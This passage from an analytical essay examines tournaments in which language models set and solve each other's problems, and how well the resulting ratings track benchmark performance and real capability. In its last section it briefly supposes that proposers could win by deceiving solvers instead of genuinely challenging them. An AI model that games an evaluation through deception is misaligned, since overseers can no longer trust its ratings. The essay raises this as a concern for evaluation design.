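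All of these figures come from a small number of models. Only 14 entrants in *The Token Games* have scores on Humanity's Last Exam, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.9. Marro and colleagues used eight models, so their result of 0.85 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.97. They give a narrower range, 0.74 to 0.95, but they obtained it by resampling the questions while keeping the same eight models, so it leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of models.

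Those eight models also fall into three obvious groups: the four strong models, then Llama 4 Maverick, Phi-4 and GPT-4o, and finally GPT-3.5. Ranking the groups correctly but ordering the models within each group at random would give an average correlation of 0.83 with a benchmark that has the same groups. The reported correlations are therefore almost no evidence that the method can put the four strong models in the right order.

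Weak entrants have a similar effect in *The Token Games*. The last two columns of this table are calculated from Henniger and Poesia's published scores. SWE-Bench Pro consists of repairs to real software, and TextQuests consists of text-based adventure games.

| Benchmark | Models with scores | Correlation, all models | Without GPT-4o | Top five in the tournament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 14 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.10 |
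| ARC-AGI-2 | 13 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| GPQA Diamond | 17 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.21 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 14 | 0.72 | 0.65 | −0.20 |
| TextQuests | 14 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.40 |

With only five models, about a quarter of random orderings would reach 0.4 or higher. The last column therefore doesn't show whether the tournament ranks the leaders well or no better than chance.

Henniger and Poesia count it as a strength that the tournament separates the top models more widely than benchmarks do. The five highest-rated models span 29% of the tournament's full range of ratings, but only 16% of the range on Humanity's Last Exam and 7% on GPQA Diamond. However, nearly two thirds of their spread in the tournament comes from GPT-5.4's 300-point lead over GPT-5.5, which scores higher than GPT-5.4 on four of the five benchmarks. Chance can't explain much of this, since repeated runs of the tournament agree so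 closely that noise lowers the correlations by at most 0.01. The tournament evidently measures something that the benchmarks don't, but it is unclear whether that is a valuable ability or only skill at this particular game.

SepaRank's higher figures are also less impressive than they look. The benchmarks largely measure the same thing, so its correlations with 13 of them are closer to one finding than to 13. A list of the models by release date would probably correlate well with most of these tests. SepaRank correlates with the benchmarks' common factor at 0.95, but so does MMLU-Pro, an ordinary multiple-choice exam, and the grade-school word problems of GSM8K correlate with it at 0.93. If SepaRank and GPQA Diamond shared only that factor, we would expect them to correlate at about 0.95 × 0.94 = 0.89, which is close to the 0.91 that Han and colleagues report.

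*LivingArena* had no entrant as weak as GPT-4o, and its results agree much less with other rankings. Chen and colleagues report a correlation of 0.31 with MMLU-Pro, based on six models, and 0.41 with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. They explain that these evaluations reward good answers, while *LivingArena* also rewards writing good questions. That can't be the whole explanation, because the correlation with MMLU-Pro falls to 0.03 if we rank the same six models by their answers alone. With only six models, though, a result of 0.31 is compatible with a true correlation of 0.8 or with none.

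Chen and colleagues also ran their ten models through Auto-Arena, in which models debate and other models pick the winner. Overall, the two rankings were uncorrelated (−0.02). They correlated moderately (0.55) in the part of Auto-Arena where the judges had reference answers, but not in the part without reference answers (−0.24).

If mutual challenge measures general capability, different schemes should also rank models similarly. *The Token Games* and *MathDuels* have seven models in common, and their overall rankings of these correlate at 0.75. *The Token Games* also shares seven models with the larger, 18-model version of *LivingArena*, but those rankings correlate at only 0.14. This is mainly because GPT-5.4 came first in one tournament and sixteenth in the other. Without it, the correlation is 0.54. Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched off in their main tournament,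 and if they did the same with GPT-5.4, that may explain its low rank.

### Writing problems and solving them

Models that are good at solving problems also tend to be good at setting them. The correlation between performance in the two roles is 0.81 in *The Token Games* and 0.76 in *LivingArena*. In *MathDuels* it is about 0.60, calculated from the ratings that Xu and colleagues published.

The rules create part of this correlation between solving and proposing. A proposer in *The Token Games* can score only if its own solution works, so being a poor solver hurts it in both roles. *LivingArena* similarly penalizes a proposer for a wrong reference answer. In *MathDuels*, where the correlation is lowest, a wrong answer hurts the proposer little because the verifier replaces it. Two of the 19 entrants also have a large effect on the *MathDuels* figure. Grok 4.20 is a good solver but the lowest-rated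 proposer, and Gemini 3 Flash at its low setting is the worst solver but the eighth-best proposer. Without them, the correlation is 0.79.

Models get better at both solving and proposing problems when they reason for longer. Xu and colleagues entered four models at a high and a low reasoning setting. At the high setting, Gemini 3.1 Pro gained just over 400 points in each role. The other three gained 310 to 680 points as solvers, but only 127 to 175 as proposers.

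Xu and colleagues conclude that proposing and solving are partly independent abilities. Two problems written by GPT-5.2 support this. One, about the topology of a space built from four spheres, requires advanced theory, yet nearly every model solved it. The other asks, in two sentences, how many ways there are to colour the corners of a regular 12-sided polygon with three colours under certain restrictions, and only 11 models got it right. An expert can tell from the first problem which method to use, but the second requires the solver to work out how to count the colourings. Predicting which kind of problem other models will fail may well be a separate skill from solving problems.

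*The Token Games* offers some further support. How often a model wins as a proposer correlates with its ARC-AGI-2 score at 0.90, and its success as a solver correlates at 0.80. For SWE-Bench Pro, the correlations are 0.57 for proposing and 0.80 for solving. This pattern would make sense if writing puzzles depended more on general reasoning and solving them depended more on reading code. But with only 13 models, the difference between 0.90 and 0.80 could easily be chance.

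A more sceptical explanation is that proposer ratings mostly reflect how a model responds to its instructions and whether it is inclined to make things difficult for others. In *MathDuels*, the extra stages of prompting raised the solvers' error rate nearly fivefold, equivalent to about 320 Elo points, or roughly half the gap between the best and worst proposers on the leaderboard. Claude Opus 4.8's helpful comments held it back in SepaRank, but it was the fourth-best proposer in *The Token Games*, where it also had far more time to reason.

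However, prompts affect the ranking only if models respond to them differently. When Chen and colleagues removed *LivingArena*'s instructions to attack weaknesses, proposers stumped their opponents slightly more often (in 8.0% of rounds instead of 7.4%), and the new ranking correlated with the original at 0.96. So differences in how readily models attack when told to can't explain much of *LivingArena*'s ranking.

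Both explanations are probably partly right. A tournament records the problems that a model writes by default, which may be much easier than the hardest ones it could write. One test would be to give Grok 4.20 a few examples of problems that strong solvers had failed to solve and see whether its own problems became much harder. If they did, its low proposer rating would be a poor measure of its mathematical ability. Until someone tries this, the solver rating is the better evidence of capability.

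### Easy questions that split a panel

SepaRank rewards disagreement, and models can disagree about questions that people find easy. One published question is whether "strawberry" contains exactly three r's, which it does. A proposer that poses this question may have found a blind spot in some of the models rather than the limit of their ability.

Humanity's First Exam shows how common such blind spots still are. Kelly and colleagues started from elementary mistakes that users had posted on social media, then wrote new questions of the same kinds. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Each initial question had to be easy to explain and solvable with common sense, and at least one of five recent models had to get it wrong at least once in four tries.

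The five best models could solve every family of four related prompts given several attempts, but on average they were consistently right on only 85.8% of the families. They mostly had the ability but did not use it every time. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across all 18 models, and longer reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text.

Occasional lapses like these are enough to earn a proposer points even when the solvers do not differ in ability. Suppose five equally able solvers each get 4% of easy questions wrong, independently, and are always certain of their answers. When only one of them gets a question wrong, the separation score is 0.64. A proposer asking easy questions at random would average about 0.12 per question, more than the 0.086 that Claude Opus 4.8 averaged in the program games.

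Over many rounds, random lapses should affect equally reliable solvers equally. Models that lapse more often will rightly get lower ratings, since reliability is valuable. But the rating then combines reliability on easy problems with ability on hard ones, so a model that never slips on simple questions could outrank one that occasionally does but can prove theorems the first one can't.

Other ratings also combine how difficult a task a system can solve with how reliably it solves easier ones. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, note that two systems can have the same average score even though one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. Suppose model A solves the 50 easiest of 100 tasks, while model B solves half the tasks at every level of difficulty. The Rasch formula gives both the same rating because it uses only the totals. Dhar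 and colleagues recommend also reporting how success falls as difficulty rises. A user could then rely on model A for any task below a known level, but could not predict which tasks model B would fail.

When people can still judge the questions, they can tell blind spots from difficulty. *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (2024) calls a question adversarial if skilled people consistently answer it correctly and computers do not. It proposes measuring this as the difference between a skilled person's chance of success and a computer's. Ambiguous questions can inflate this difference, so the method also accounts for how much human experts disagree. A SepaRank organizer could use such a check on general-knowledge questions today, but not on questions that no human expert can answer.

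### The case against a single scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that any single-number measure of general intelligence depends on an arbitrary choice. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and it is more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. There are a great many of both, and no neutral way to list and weight them. One formula might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, while another, about equally plausible, would give a very different result.

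AI has been called a "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman abilities with failures that few people would make. People have blind spots too, and nobody concludes that we lack general intelligence because optical illusions fool us. By the same reasoning, a model may be extremely capable even if it miscounts coffee mugs. It may also excel at one type of test and be poor at much else. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) takes a similar view and proposes mapping each system's different capacities instead of asking whether it crosses a threshold.

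Models' test scores are highly correlated, which makes the choice of weights less important. Suppose we split 14 tests into two groups of seven and average each group. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.8, the two averages correlate at 0.97, so it hardly matters which group we use. If every pair correlates at only 0.2, the averages correlate at 0.64, and the choice matters a lot. Chilson and Schwitzgebel agree that a single scale loses a huge amount of information to the extent that the correlations are weak. They find weak correlations across animal species and, to some extent, within species, but Han and colleagues found strong ones among language models.

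This reply works when one model is worse than another on any sensible weighting, as GPT-4o is compared with GPT-5.5, but it doesn't work for the leading models. Among the models that Henniger and Poesia compared, Gemini 3.1 Pro is best on Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.5 on ARC-AGI-2, Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro and GPT-5.4 in the tournament. Which of the four is most capable depends on the task, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue.

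The correlations may also result from how companies currently build models. Today's leading models learn from similar text and go through similar training, so progress tends to raise all their scores together. Chilson and Schwitzgebel observe that even if IQ tests track broader abilities in people, the link need not hold for other kinds of mind. Likewise, a future system trained very differently could do well in a tournament without the other abilities that go with a high rating today.

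### Beyond the range of human tests

People would most want to use mutual challenge when their own tests no longer work, but all the comparisons above used models that those tests could still measure. Among the entrants in *The Token Games*, the highest score was 45.9% on Humanity's Last Exam and 77.5% on ARC-AGI-2. A rating could track ability within that range but not above it, for example because the judges can no longer follow the questions or because proposers do better by deceiving the solvers than by challenging them.

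One way to test the ratings without relying on human benchmarks is to enter the same model twice with different amounts of reasoning. However far the model is beyond us, we can be fairly sure that the version with more reasoning is more capable, so a sound tournament should rank it higher. The published results contain six such pairs, four in *MathDuels* and two in *The Token Games*. In all six, the version with more reasoning has the higher overall rating, by at least 233 points. This is encouraging, but it tests only one kind of difference between systems, and it checks the order of the two versions, not the size of the gap.

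Board games offer a second test. Xu and colleagues note that AlphaZero, which taught itself chess, shogi and Go, is rated on its games against other programs. Comparative ratings can therefore work above human level when the rules of a game decide who has won. To test mutual challenge, researchers could have several chess programs set one another positions and ask whether White can force a win. Complete databases contain the correct answers for positions with up to seven pieces. The researchers could hide these answers from the tournament, let the programs or weaker judges settle the results, and then compare the ratings with the programs' true accuracy. The consistency checks published in 2023 tested superhuman chess programs for contradictions but did not compute ratings. None of the teams behind the tournaments reports such an experiment.

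A third approach is to give weak models the role that people would have with superhuman systems. Marro and colleagues replaced their human adjudicators with models, but people had decided so few of the outcomes that the change could not affect the ranking much. The weaker proposers in SKATE provide a little more evidence. Three models later attempted all the valid puzzles from *The Token Games* and solved between 57% and 81% of them. Their average failure rate on each proposer's puzzles correlated at 0.99 with how often that proposer had stumped its opponents. So fairly weak solvers can rank much stronger proposers, at least when a program checks the answers.

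In a more demanding version, two leading models would compete on problems whose answers the researchers know, and much weaker models would serve as the critics, the judges and the other solvers on the panel. If the tournament still ranked the leaders correctly across many such pairs, there would be good reason to trust it with systems as far ahead of us as the leaders are ahead of the weaker models. The experiment could be run now because it needs no superhuman system.

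Researchers could also publish ratings before a harder test exists and see how well they predict its results. Marro and colleagues checked their predictions only on other questions from the same tournament. *The Token Games* has already made a risky prediction by rating GPT-5.4 about 300 points above GPT-5.5, contrary to most existing benchmarks. If GPT-5.4 does better on future reasoning tests that neither model has seen, the tournament will have detected something that the existing tests missed.
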